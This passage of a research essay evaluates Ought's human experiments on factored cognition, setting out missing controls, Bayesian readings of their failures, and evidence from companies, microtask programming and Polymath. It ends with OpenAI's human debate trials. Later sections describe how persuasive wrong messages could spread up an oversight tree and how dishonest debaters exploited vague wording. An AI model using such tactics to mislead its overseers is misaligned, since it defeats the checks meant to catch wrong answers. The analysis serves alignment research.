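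A comparison with people working alone would have taken little time. Having three people read each of the 51 reviews for ten minutes would have taken about 25 hours, a sixth of the time Ought's participants worked in one week of October 2019. In the relay, testing each player alone on similar puzzles would have identified those who couldn't solve them, so that Ought could have set their failures aside.

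The experiments also lacked a comparison between a team's early and late performance. Ought learned from its first internal trials that it wanted a mostly stable group who could become experts at breaking down questions. To tell whether teams fell short because they lacked practice or because decomposition limited them, Ought needed to give one team matched tasks over several months and see whether its results kept rising towards what its members achieved alone or levelled off well below that. Some of the 2019 judges may have played long enough to show such a trend, but Ought published no results by experience.

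Ample time would have let the experiments distinguish wrong answers from unfinished ones. An experimenter could set a generous limit in advance, such as fifty times as long as one person needs, and report how many trees give the right answer, give the wrong answer or don't finish. The SAT sessions lasted an hour, and a single question took at least that long. The judging trees could run for months, but they had no overall limit after which an unfinished tree counted as a failure. Only the film-review experiment avoided this problem, because Ought fixed the size of each tree before the judges started.

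The most useful missing comparison was probably a positive control, meaning a task that everyone knows how to break into parts, such as long multiplication. If a group can't multiply two large numbers through a tree of sub-questions, the problem is with the software, the instructions or the group. If the same group multiplies reliably but fails at reading-comprehension questions, the problem is more likely to be with the reading. One such test would have addressed Goldhaber's uncertainty about both the teams and the software.

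Ought came close to this twice. Elkins's lambda calculus exercise showed that a question-answering program can carry out a decomposition, but he was one engineer who knew exactly what he was building. In January 2020, after it had finished its last factored evaluation experiment, Ought suggested starting with an even simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic.

The final comparison, between shallow and deep trees, would test Ought's hypothesis most directly. If decomposition works, people with the same small amount of context should be able to handle harder tasks as their trees get deeper. Testing this requires giving every worker the same amount of text at every tree depth, and using tasks that shallow trees can't handle, since otherwise extra depth couldn't improve the results.

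Of the four experiments, only the film-review experiment deliberately varied depth, but its judges had unequal context limits. Ought recognised this and wanted future experiments to give every judge the same amount of text. It also wanted to define more of the experiment in advance and have people write root claims independently of the trees that support them. With those changes, a clear rise in accuracy from depth 1 to depth 3 would have been good evidence that decomposition caused the improvement.

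The table shows how far each experiment got:

| Comparison | Relay | SAT reading | 650-character judges | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same people with full context | Absent: rough solo estimates for ten puzzles | Absent: rough solo estimate | Absent: Ought assumed that full readers would spot the lie | Absent: one expert set each correct answer |
| Trained, stable teams | Absent: no published results from later team games | Partial: at most seven hours of practice | Partial: months of part-time play, with late feedback | Partial: some experienced participants, no comparison by experience |
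| Ample time | Partial: a few long chains | Absent: one-hour sessions | Partial: months available, but no verdict in at least one tree | Present: judgments for every step of 49 trees |
| Tasks known to divide well | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: staff chose claims to suit depth-2 trees |
| Rising depth with fixed context | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: three depths, unequal context |

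Ought's designs improved over time, and the film-review experiment has the fewest gaps. But no experiment measured how well the same people would have done if given the whole task, so even the overhead figures for the relay and the SAT sessions rely on guesses about that performance.

### Why an expected failure is weak evidence

Before anyone had played the relay, Rohin Shah wrote down a forecast for Shlegeris's example problem about rearranging the digits of cubes, which Shlegeris thought he could probably solve in five hours. Shah thought ten-minute turns made it nearly impossible, because explaining an idea is hard even between two copies of the same person, and much harder between strangers. He predicted it would take more than 50 times as long, which is more than 250 hours of work, or more than 1,500 players with ten minutes each.

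Shah's intuition was that the chain would never finish unless it reached an expert who could solve the whole problem in one turn. He thought this must be partly wrong, since players would develop clever strategies, but he expected that to take a long time. A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible to him, though he was quite uncertain how much slower a relay would be.

Years later, Shah quoted this forecast as evidence that he had anticipated the relay's results. The match isn't as close as that suggests, because most of Ought's puzzles were nearer to the 45-minute problem than to the five-hour one. But his explanation fits well, since players struggled to get each other up to speed. Shah said in hindsight that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on harder problems.

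Shah is also more hopeful about decomposition than Wentworth, partly because he thinks human companies are a poor guide to how groups of AI systems would work. Someone can therefore think decomposition is promising and still expect a group of beginners to fail when each has ten minutes. A failure that both sides expect shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. After a failure,

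odds of a barrier = earlier odds × P(failure if there is a barrier) ÷ P(failure if there isn't).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a barrier to decomposing hard reasoning. They expect an experiment with untrained people, short turns and new software to fail with probability 0.95 if there is a barrier and 0.85 if there isn't. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, so a failure raises their belief in a barrier to about 53%.

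Suppose a team has trained for months, has plenty of time, easily solves the same tasks when it sees them whole, and has passed a test on multiplication. It might fail with probability 0.9 if there is a barrier to decomposition, but only 0.3 if there isn't. A failure would then be three times as likely with a barrier as without one, and would raise belief in a barrier from 50% to 75%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the missing comparisons would have had the same kind of effect, because ruling out other reasons for failing makes failure less likely when there is no barrier.

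Shah thought Ought had generally tried things that would help build a case for safety if they succeeded, and hadn't looked for things whose failure would show that factored cognition can't work. He thought this was why Ought talked about tasks as challenging as the hardest exercise in a textbook. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve one without additional tricks, and he didn't think Ought did either. These tricks would make it possible to build much larger trees, for example by automating common decompositions, reusing earlier answers and possibly using machine learning.

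On a test that hard, the probability of success might be 0.15 if there is no barrier and 0.01 if there is one. Someone who started at even odds would put the chance of a barrier at about 6% after a success, but only at 54% after a failure. Tests like this are worth running to find out whether a promising idea can work, but most of them will probably teach us little.

Shah's description fits Ought's ambitions better than it fits the four experiments. SAT questions and album reviews are easy for anyone who can read the whole text, and were hard here only because of the restrictions on time and context. Reliable success on them would have been encouraging, but far from enough to show that decomposition can handle problems that no single person can solve. Using these tasks therefore reduced what Ought could have learned from success, while making failure only slightly more informative.

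### Whether the failures add up

Wentworth sees much less room for doubt. He expected the experiments to fail completely, and thinks anyone who has worked at a company should have predicted the outcome. Even without his evidence about companies, someone could argue that the failures together count against the method. Ought tried volunteers and paid contractors, relays and trees, and both producing and judging answers. Each failure can be explained separately, but if the method needs a different explanation every time, it probably has something wrong with it.

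This argument is partly right. Small pieces of evidence add up if they are independent, meaning that once you know whether there is a barrier, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Four independent failures would raise belief in a barrier from 50% to 61% with the weaker figures above, and to 99% with the stronger ones.

But suppose the experiments shared a problem, for example that nobody yet knew how to write good sub-questions. Say that, if there is no barrier, the chance of a shared problem that makes every experiment fail is 70%, and that without this problem each experiment fails half the time. If there is no barrier, any one experiment still has an 85% chance of failing. But four failures now raise belief in a barrier only to 53%, hardly more than a single failure does, because the first failure already made the shared problem likely.

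The last column of the table makes the same calculation for the stronger figures, with a 20% chance of a shared problem and a one-in-eight chance of failure without it:

| Chance of failure with and without a barrier | Belief after one failure | After four independent failures | After four failures with a possible shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 53% | 61% | 53% |
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 75% | 99% | 77% |

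Ought's four experiments had a lot in common. Ought was a small organisation and designed them all within about 16 months. Three used questions about short texts, where irony, tone and scattered remarks cause problems whatever the experiment's rules. The SAT sessions and the judging game both used an app called Mosaic.

Some people probably took part in more than one of the experiments, too. OpenAI staff took part in both the relay and the SAT sessions. Ought thanks "Erol C A" and "Liam D" among the participants who gave many hours to the film-review experiment. They are very likely Erol Can Akbaba and Liam Donovan, two of the people who devised strategies for the judging game.

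The relay differed most from the other experiments because it used mathematical puzzles and had no tree of questions. Its failures are therefore the most likely to be independent of theirs. But many of them are among the least informative, because players dropped those puzzles early.

Most of the results also weren't plain failures, and counting them as failures ignores the partial successes. Some of these successes are a little surprising under the barrier explanation, though its supporters can reply that the easiest tasks in any set can always be decomposed.

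The best case for treating the failures as cumulative evidence is that trees grew too large both when participants produced answers and when they judged them. If the large trees had come only from having to produce answers, switching to judging should have fixed them, and it didn't. This should count as stronger evidence of a barrier to decomposition than the weaker figures in the table suggest. But inexperienced people may ask too many questions in both settings. The experiments can't rule this out, because Ought never tried either kind of tree with a group that had shown it could divide up an easier task.

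The experiments seem closer to the first row than the second. Early attempts were quite likely to go badly even if decomposition works, and the failures shared too many possible causes for four of them to count as separate tests.

### How the programme ended

Ought stopped the experiments before making any of these comparisons properly. It ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and published no further experiment of this kind, although in its January 2020 write-up it still listed things it wanted to improve "next time".

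Ought continued to receive money for related work. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) records a grant of $1,593,333 in January 2020 and describes Ought as conducting research on factored cognition. Ought later announced $3.8 million in donations, including $900,000 from Christiano, in *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. The group said there that it was working in small-scale settings and "mostly with human experts", but gave no details of any new experiments on decomposition.

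By October 2020 Ought had built Elicit, a tool that helped people make forecasts by breaking questions into parts, assigning probabilities and keeping track of their reasons. Ought planned for language models to gradually take over more of this work. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) counts factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate among the "yet unproven approaches" that machine learning would probably need to exceed human performance on such questions. So Ought hadn't given up on decomposition, but it didn't claim that its experiments had shown it works. Ought also called human work "too expensive" to make good reasoning abundant, but it gave this as an argument for automation in general, not as the reason for ending the experiments.

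In a comment on Evans's announcement of the film-review results, Wei Dai asked whether this was Ought's final update on the experiments, since the group had talked about doing more and he couldn't find anything newer. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Nobody appears to have replied to him there.

In August 2022, someone asked Ought whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit. Its staff named several researchers elsewhere who were interested, but didn't explain why Ought's own experiments with people had ended.

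Ought's leaders have since partly answered Wei Dai's question by explaining why they turned to Elicit. Stuhlmüller described Elicit as the "natural continuation" of the work with human participants. He wrote that language models could now do the sub-tasks, and that working on a real application had helped narrow the gap between Ought's research assumptions and actual use.

Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought as chief operating officer in June 2019, gave another reason in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. She said that she and Stuhlmüller were both "product people at heart" and wanted to help people more directly than through research, which has an effect only if somebody else builds it into a product. She dated the decision to build a product to the start of 2021. Ought had announced the forecasting version of Elicit a few months earlier,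 so she may have meant the later version, a research assistant.

Neither of them said that Ought stopped because the experiments had failed, or because it had concluded that people can't divide up hard reasoning. Their explanations are compatible with disappointment about the results, but equally with thinking that people had become an unnecessarily slow and expensive way to study the question. The end of the programme is therefore not good evidence that people can't divide up hard reasoning. In the same interview, Stuhlmüller said that if the models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments on them.

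## Evidence from crowd work and organisations

Companies were dividing up intellectual work long before Ought did, and Wentworth thinks their record is bad enough that Ought's results were predictable. Researchers have also studied crowd work, in which many people, often recruited online, each do a small part of a job. These studies are more encouraging, but workers in most of them had help that Ought's participants didn't have.

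### Wentworth's argument from companies

Wentworth made his case in a 2022 post that he called an uncharitable rant. He said it conveyed his intuitions, and that his considered views are usually more charitable. When a reader complained that such rants are deliberately one-sided and leave others to correct them, he agreed, but thought the rants did more good than harm.

His argument has roughly four steps:

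1. Companies could make a lot of money by dividing cognitive work well, so they have strong incentives to learn how.
2. They still do it badly, which he thinks is obvious to anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people.
3. Ought's participants had no better method than companies have.
4. Their failure was therefore predictable.

The first step is hard to dispute. To support the second, Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who is also a legal expert would write a much better contract than the two of them could. He has seen the same thing firsthand with product designers who can also program.

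He accepts that some work divides well, including production lines and most competitive markets, but he claims that people can't divide problems in general. An alignment scheme built on decomposition has to split every sub-problem that comes up, and he thinks a single one that people can't split could ruin the whole effort.

Whether companies divide work "badly" depends on the comparison. Wentworth compares the owner and the lawyer with one person who knows everything both of them know. Often no such person exists, so the relevant comparison is with one ordinary person working alone. One commenter made this second comparison, objecting that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't, and that nearly all the Y Combinator start-ups that sold or went public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success tends to cause hiring, and that Instagram had about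 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people have 100 times as many hours as one person. The relevant question for decomposition is whether a group can succeed when each member does only a small part of the work.

Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would then do ten times as much as one person, so it would need ten times the labour for the same output. That overhead is close to the one in Ought's SAT sessions, and Christiano and colleagues' training scheme could still work with it. So even if companies are as inefficient as Wentworth believes, that wouldn't rule out factored cognition.

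The inference from companies to Ought's experiments is weaker. A company can let a new engineer spend three months learning the product because the engineer will use that knowledge for years. Since companies can provide context at fairly low cost, they have little reason to perfect ways of working without it. The absence of successful companies built on ten-minute contributions from strangers shows that isolating people is usually not worthwhile, but it doesn't show that it can't work.

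Still, if people who can talk to each other all day struggle to divide their work, people who can exchange only a few hundred characters will probably struggle more. This was a good reason to expect Ought's beginners to fail, but it is much weaker evidence about a trained group or the workers in a trained model's tree.

Byun thought people could endlessly exchange real-world examples for and against decomposition without learning much. She was more interested in how alignment researchers should update on each other's results, for instance by registering experiments in advance. Wentworth answered that everyday examples provide far more evidence than experiments and take far fewer resources. He added that the two sides don't need the same number of examples. Because alignment schemes need most cognitive problems to be divisible, he argued, a long list of problems that people fail to divide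 would be enough to rule them out.

His point about the asymmetry holds only if the examples on the list really are indivisible. A badly written contract shows that this owner and this lawyer didn't communicate well enough, but some sequence of questions might still have brought out what the owner wanted. Everyday examples share this weakness with Ought's experiments, because nobody knows how the people would have done with practice and a better method.

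### Problems that cross boundaries

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who previously worked on engineering teams, gave a more specific reason for doubt in the same discussion. He agrees that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. He expects the project to fail if they are replaced by 100 people who each have a tenth of the time.

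At his last job, Byrnes would sketch the algorithms for a project, read the specifications of its lasers and programmable chips, and work out what the users needed. He did all of these tasks, though he wasn't the best person for each, because the best solution to a problem with the laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip can disappear once somebody realises that the users need something slightly different.

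Suppose a worker in a decomposition tree gets the sub-question "Which available laser has twice the power of this one?" The worker can answer it perfectly. But if a better algorithm would make the existing laser good enough, the worker has no way to discover this, and the person who knows about algorithms never hears that there was a problem with the laser. The team then buys an expensive laser it doesn't need, even though every step was correct.

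Byrnes has also compared factored cognition to attending a meeting, presenting a report and leaving. In a normal meeting, you might sit quietly for an hour and then speak up because someone suggests an idea you tried last week. If you have already left, nobody learns that the idea didn't work. The worker who found Clara's sarcastic remark in the orchard example was in the same position.

Other accounts of engineering give Byrnes some support. The opening statement in *How to partition teams to move fast*, a debate about engineering teams, says that changing one part of a design often subtly affects another. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Microsoft Makes Large Teams Work Like Small Teams* reports a widespread view that small, talented teams are best for complex tasks, partly because they can communicate and keep their ideas consistent more easily.

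But people can do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of the whole. Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, argues that programmers on large systems with high staff turnover can't understand everything and have to do their best in the part they work on. Programmers still maintain such systems, which counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's claim. But they can read neighbouring code or ask a colleague when a change has a surprising effect, so they aren't isolated in the way factored cognition requires.

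Withholding information sometimes even helps. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by Miton and Jackson on how people distribute the thinking that complex technologies require. One method is to limit what each user has to deal with. A car's simple controls, for example, let almost anyone drive without understanding the engine, but engineers who did understand it designed those controls. The example shows that experts can prepare a task for people who know very little, which is easier than having those people work out how to divide it themselves.

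### Would workers with the same goal do better?

Wei Dai offered a different explanation for why companies work badly. Economic theories of the firm attribute most inefficiencies to people having different interests. Employees who want credit and promotion, for example, distort what they report. If everyone in these models wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency would disappear, and it would be puzzling why large hierarchical firms exist. The workers in HCH are copies of one person trying to answer one question, so evidence from companies might not apply to them.

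Wentworth replied that credit assignment, working out whose contribution made a result better or worse, is hard even when nobody is cheating. For instance, people learn from prices what a resource is worth elsewhere, and a group with a single shared goal would still need that information. The start-ups he had worked at, with about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, also had plenty of coordination problems.

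A member of the team behind the forum LessWrong backed Wentworth with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest about their exposure to Covid, yet they spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Most of the negotiation stopped after they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The example supports Wentworth because honest people with similar goals still found coordination time-consuming, but it also supports his opponents because a better method solved most of the problem.

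Ought's experience supports Wentworth on this point. Participants in the 2018 reading sessions had no obvious reason to work against each other, but they were still slow. The late feedback in the judging game was a credit-assignment problem, which participants can't fix just by being willing to cooperate.

Wei Dai accepted that such work can take a lot of labour but wasn't sure this would matter in HCH, where labour is in theory free and unlimited. He was fairly sceptical of HCH himself, but he complained that Wentworth hadn't explained why shared goals and unlimited labour together would still not be enough.

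Shah thought workers in an AI system would have two advantages over employees. They would be identical, which should mean less politics. They could also reuse agreed protocols for dividing work and reporting results, since copies of one model need to learn a protocol only once, while employees each have to learn it separately.

The second advantage could be very large. Each of the 10,101 workers in Ought's example of an HCH tree works for only 15 minutes. If each worker were a different person who needed a 40-hour week of training, the training would take 404,040 hours, about 160 times as long as the work. Copies of one model would need only 40 hours of training in total. No company would train people so thoroughly for such short jobs, so companies provide almost no evidence of what well-trained people could do in them.

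Wentworth accepted this advantage. He thought that proposals like HCH should make any dependence on it more prominent, and that testing it on humans should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing some work of this kind.

Shah pictured a group of copies of himself doing much better than he would alone, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth agreed that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. Both therefore expected identical workers to benefit from cooperation, at least in small numbers and without strict isolation. They disagreed about very large trees. Shah found these much harder to picture but thought they would probably work, while Wentworth pointed out that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

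### Persuasive messages that spread up the tree

Wentworth also worried about a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the assigned sub-question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker passes the message up the tree, whether or not it's correct. In a huge tree, many such messages appear, and the ones people find hardest to ignore reach the top.

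A small calculation shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose every worker asks *b* sub-questions, a worker *d* levels down produces a persuasive but wrong message with probability *e*, and each person above passes it on with probability *q*. There are *b*ᵈ workers at that level, so the expected number of their messages that reach the top is

*e* × (*bq*)ᵈ.

If *bq* is less than 1, messages from deeper levels die out. If it is more than 1, they multiply. With three sub-questions each and a 1% chance of a bad message, the numbers are:

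| Chance that each person passes it on | Expected messages from 5 levels down | From 10 levels down | From 15 levels down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Workers with three sub-questions each therefore have to stop more than two-thirds of these messages. With 100 assistants each, as in Ought's HCH example, they would have to stop more than 99%.

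The calculation assumes that people at different levels judge a message independently, which identical workers wouldn't do. An argument that fools one copy will probably fool the copy above it, so the uniformity that reduces politics could make this problem worse. However, workers can greatly reduce *q* by checking a message before passing it on. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the workers could run experiments. He thought copies of himself would watch for such messages, but he wasn't confident that this would be enough.

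Another commenter suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the labour to checking, incentives and training, which is impractical for most human projects but might be possible for a tree of copies. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do that work too, and that designing good checks seemed about as hard as alignment. Ought's experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because their trees were too small for this kind of selection to have much effect.

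### Programming in microtasks

Crowd-work researchers have measured some of what Wentworth and his critics argued about. In microtask programming, each developer gets a short, self-contained job, such as writing part of one function. When someone changes a function, the software finds the code that depends on it and creates jobs to update that code.

Aghayi and LaToza, computer scientists at George Mason University, ran a controlled experiment that compared microtask programming with ordinary programming. The microtask teams were seven times as large and progressed 5.76 times as fast, but each developer was less productive by a factor of 1.3. Code quality didn't differ significantly. New developers started contributing 3.7 times as quickly in the microtask teams.

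An overhead of about 1.3 is far below the roughly 12 of Ought's SAT sessions. It's also much lower than the square-root guess implies, since under that guess a team of seven would work only about 2.6 times as fast as one person. The shorter start-up time is particularly relevant to Ought's relay, where players could spend most of a ten-minute turn catching up.

LaToza and other collaborators had earlier tried the method under conditions closer to Ought's. They put 12 graduate students and staff in separate rooms, let them communicate only through the software, and asked them to build a game of checkers in about an hour and a quarter. The group completed 265 microtasks in 14.25 hours of total labour, a little over three minutes each, and wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests. This shows that people can do useful programming in very short steps. But they didn't finish the game, and without a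 solo comparison the study doesn't show how much efficiency they lost by dividing the work.

In a later study, developers completed 1,008 microtasks and produced 490 lines of code and 149 tests. They completed about two microtasks for every line of code, partly because the system relied on repeated revision to improve quality. Each type of microtask took less than five minutes on average.

Finding bugs was harder to divide. LaToza and his collaborators cited a study showing that developers often need more context than the code in front of them, so having a different person inspect each function may not be enough. Instead, they let a worker test one function using stand-in results for the other functions it calls. The worker then needs to know what those functions should return but not how they work.

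A test like this might have exposed the faulty line in the relay's Step Numbers program, and a player could have written such a test without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

These developers had much more help in dividing the work than Ought's participants did. The researchers had decided in advance what kinds of task there would be, and the software generated the individual tasks. In *Implementing Microservices through Microtasks*, for example, a worker identifies one behaviour that a function should have, writes a test for it, implements it and fixes any errors. According to the paper, some earlier methods relied on a single developer to write every task by hand, which limits how large a project can get.

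The workers also knew that they were writing software, and a function's name and description often reveal what the program is for. Even so, LaToza's group later added a system for asking questions about the project, which a crowd used over 30 hours. The need for this system suggests that some tasks were not completely self-contained.

Microtask programming is good evidence that the relay's failures came from how it was carried out, because better tools and a sensible procedure overcame similar difficulties. It is weaker evidence about reading and argument, because a function has defined inputs and outputs that a computer can test quickly, and there is no such test for a claim like "the reviewer was disappointed by the album".

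### Articles written in pieces

The Knowledge Accelerator, which Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur presented in 2016, handled questions closer to the open-ended ones that interested Ought. Crowd workers used it to answer a question by combining information from different sources into an article, and each worker saw only part of the whole. The questions included "How do I unclog my bathroom drain?" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016).

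*The Knowledge Accelerator* (Hahn et al., 2016) explains that earlier crowdsourcing systems for complex work often relied on a few people to keep track of the big picture. Hahn and his colleagues wanted software to do this instead. Across a range of topics, the resulting articles compared well with the top sources on the web, and their quality ratings approached or exceeded those of carefully edited, reputable sites.

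The workers' small contributions succeeded in producing a larger piece of writing. But Hahn and his colleagues had designed the sequence of steps in advance, so the workers didn't have to invent a decomposition. Workers who looked for sources also needed to know the question to judge which sources were useful. Much of the hard thinking was already in those sources. For example, somebody had already worked out how to unclog a drain, and the crowd had to find, select and organise the advice. Inferring that a character in a story is being sarcastic is a different kind of task, because the sarcasm may not be stated anywhere in the story.

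The order of steps matters most when a subject is unfamiliar. In *Crowdlines*, a study of crowds that build outlines from several sources, Luther, Hahn and colleagues observe that novices struggle in a new area partly because they don't yet know which topics are most important. The first worker in one of Ought's trees had the same difficulty with a passage they hadn't read.

Fixed steps also have a drawback. In 2017, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine published case studies of six teams, with 22 crowd workers in total, that each had to build a complex website or web application. The teams followed workflows, which are plans that set out in advance who does what and in which order. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they learned something new. Retelny and her colleagues suggested that complex work may remain a fundamental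 limitation of this kind of crowdsourcing.

These workers knew the overall goal and could chat with each other, so they had far more context than Ought's participants. Their difficulties are therefore evidence against planning everything in advance, which is how the Knowledge Accelerator avoided asking workers to decompose anything. Ought's participants could adapt to a degree by asking new sub-questions as they went along. But a participant who saw that a sub-question was misguided could only say so in a reply and hope that the person above had time to change course.

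### Polymath

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a mathematical problem together in public. Participants in the resulting project, Polymath, looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if you fill in any fixed share, however small, of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board, you can't avoid completing a line once the board has enough dimensions.

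Gowers encouraged people to post small, unfinished ideas instead of working on the problem alone. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers then announced that they had very probably found a proof.

Polymath therefore resembled factored cognition in the size of its contributions, but it had no context limit. Everyone knew the problem and could read every comment. The discussion ran to about 170,000 words, or roughly a million characters, and would take more than 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute. By comparison, a relay player had ten minutes, and a judge in Ought's 2019 game had 650 characters. A Polymath participant could notice that a remark from a week earlier solved the current problem, which Byrnes thinks isolated workers can't do.

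Polymath's early success makes it less likely that Ought's participants struggled simply because many people were each contributing a little. Polymath and the Knowledge Accelerator both combined many small contributions successfully, Polymath by letting everyone see the whole problem and the Knowledge Accelerator by having researchers plan the steps. Ought's Mosaic participants couldn't see the whole problem and had no steps planned for them. But one success by a self-selected group that included some of the world's best mathematicians doesn't show that shared context was decisive, and later Polymath projects had mixed results.

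Wentworth's preferences fit this reading. He expected copies of himself to refuse to work in a tree like HCH, but thought they would do fine if organised more like a society, with small teams working in person, public forums and rewards for solving problems.

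## Theoretical arguments for and against a barrier

The record of companies and crowds shows only how well particular groups have divided their work. Theory bears more directly on how well any group could divide it.

### Small steps can carry out any computation

The best demonstration that decompositions exist comes from Affable, the Ought prototype that Derek Elkins used to run the lambda calculus. Elkins asked it to evaluate two expressions and supplied the steps himself:

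(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

λx.x is a function that returns its input. In the first expression, that input is another function, λy.y, so the result is λy.y. The function λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first, so the second expression reduces to λw.w.

Evaluating these expressions takes only a few kinds of step, such as noting the value of x and looking it up later. Affable stored what Elkins did at each kind of step and repeated it when that kind recurred. The two expressions covered every kind of step in the language, so Affable could evaluate any other expression without him. For example, it could raise numbers to powers and run programs that loop forever.

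The lambda calculus can express any computation, so any computation divides into small steps like these. That includes recognising sarcasm, if a reader's brain does this by some kind of computation. But Elkins knew the rules before he started, whereas nobody knows the rules by which a reader recognises sarcasm. Following them might also take an astronomical number of steps. The barrier explanation therefore has to be that the decomposition is too hard to find or takes too many steps to carry out, not that none exists.

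### A tree that exists and a tree that people can find

Rohin Shah distinguished two forms of the factored cognition hypothesis in a comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the weak form, every question with a correct answer has some tree of sub-answers that supports it. A person can check the answers at the bottom of the tree, and each higher answer assuming the ones below it are right. The person also never accepts a wrong answer when the sub-answers are right.

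In the strong form, people can find the tree themselves. Given any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into sub-questions and combine the replies into a correct answer. Shah thinks HCH and iterated amplification need the strong form. Debate needs only the weak form, but it also needs debaters capable enough to find the tree.

Shah argues that whether the weak form implies the strong one depends on how much computation you allow. With enough computation, people could try every possible tree. But if a tree contains 13 questions that somebody has to split, and each has 20 plausible splits, there are 20¹³ possible trees, or about 80 quadrillion. A search is practical only if people can recognise a bad split early.

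Ought's SAT sessions tested the strong form on a small scale, since participants had to find their own sub-questions. The film-review experiment was closer to the weak form, because staff who had read the whole review built the trees. Judges rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, but the weak form requires only that some tree works for each claim. Someone else might have built a better tree, so the weak form is almost impossible to refute by experiment. It is also bolder than its name suggests. The essay's author objected that it implies every question with a right answer has an argument people can check.

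### Understanding a problem takes many rounds

In January 2021, Rafael Harth ended a series of posts on factored cognition by arguing that finding the sub-questions may be most of the work of solving a problem, and that people can't easily delegate it. He compares someone who thinks alone about a problem for a hundred years with someone at the top of an HCH tree who has an hour. Both split the problem into sub-questions, but the solitary thinker can use what they learn from each answer to ask a better question, and can do this millions of times, while the person in the tree has time for only a few rounds.

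In Harth's simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c* of what they already understand. After *t* questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of

(1 + *c*)ᵗ.

Suppose the person in the tree asks 20 questions and gets such good answers that *c* is 0.5. Their understanding grows about 3,300-fold. If the solitary thinker gains only a thousandth as much from each question, they need about 16,000 questions to catch up. At ten seconds a question, that takes 45 hours, and after that they keep pulling ahead. The person in the tree would need more rounds to keep up. More assistants wouldn't help, because the answers are already excellent.

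The person in the tree could instead ask an assistant which questions to ask. Harth doubts that this works, because good questions usually depend on the answers to earlier ones, and choosing them all in advance would be about as hard as solving the problem. To get advice halfway through, the person would have to explain in writing everything they have understood so far, which Harth regards as a separate problem. Skills that take many examples to learn are particularly hard to pass on in writing.

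Someone who runs out of time can get around the limit on rounds by writing down what they have understood and asking a fresh assistant to continue from there, and that assistant can do the same. Ought's relay worked this way, with any number of rounds allowed but everything having to pass through the notes. The three Prize Strings players managed this easily, while on some other puzzles a player spent the whole turn reading. So Harth's argument depends mostly on how much understanding people can write down, and the relay suggests that this varies a lot from one problem to another.

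His evidence is largely introspective. For example, he learned only by writing several early posts in his series that the sub-questions they answered were unhelpful. He also gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to get people with no knowledge of a subject, each working for at most 30 minutes, to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the series, he would have said 50% to 60%. But Ought had ended its experiments a year earlier, so it never tested his prediction.

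Harth thinks debate avoids these problems because the debaters can understand the whole subject before they start. The judge only has to follow an argument, which takes far fewer skills than finding one.

### OpenAI's debates about physics

While Ought's judges were reading album reviews in the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI was testing debate with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between two people who understood a physics problem, one honest and one dishonest, in front of a judge who didn't understand it. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. One participant, Erol Akbaba, also devised one of Ought's strategies for judges.

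The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Such questions need little mathematics but easily confuse people who don't know the concepts.

The first debates were free-form and unreliable, even with very smart judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then made each debater split their argument into two to four claims, within a 250-character limit. The debate moved to one disputed claim at a time until the judge had only a narrow point to settle.

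Dishonest debaters exploited vague wording. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, "the displacement of the iceberg" could include the air or leave it out, and the dishonest debater chose whichever meaning was convenient at the time. To prevent this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent who hadn't seen the later part of the debate. If the copy gave a different meaning, the debater could show the judge the inconsistency. People can't copy themselves, so the team proposed having a teammate stand in.

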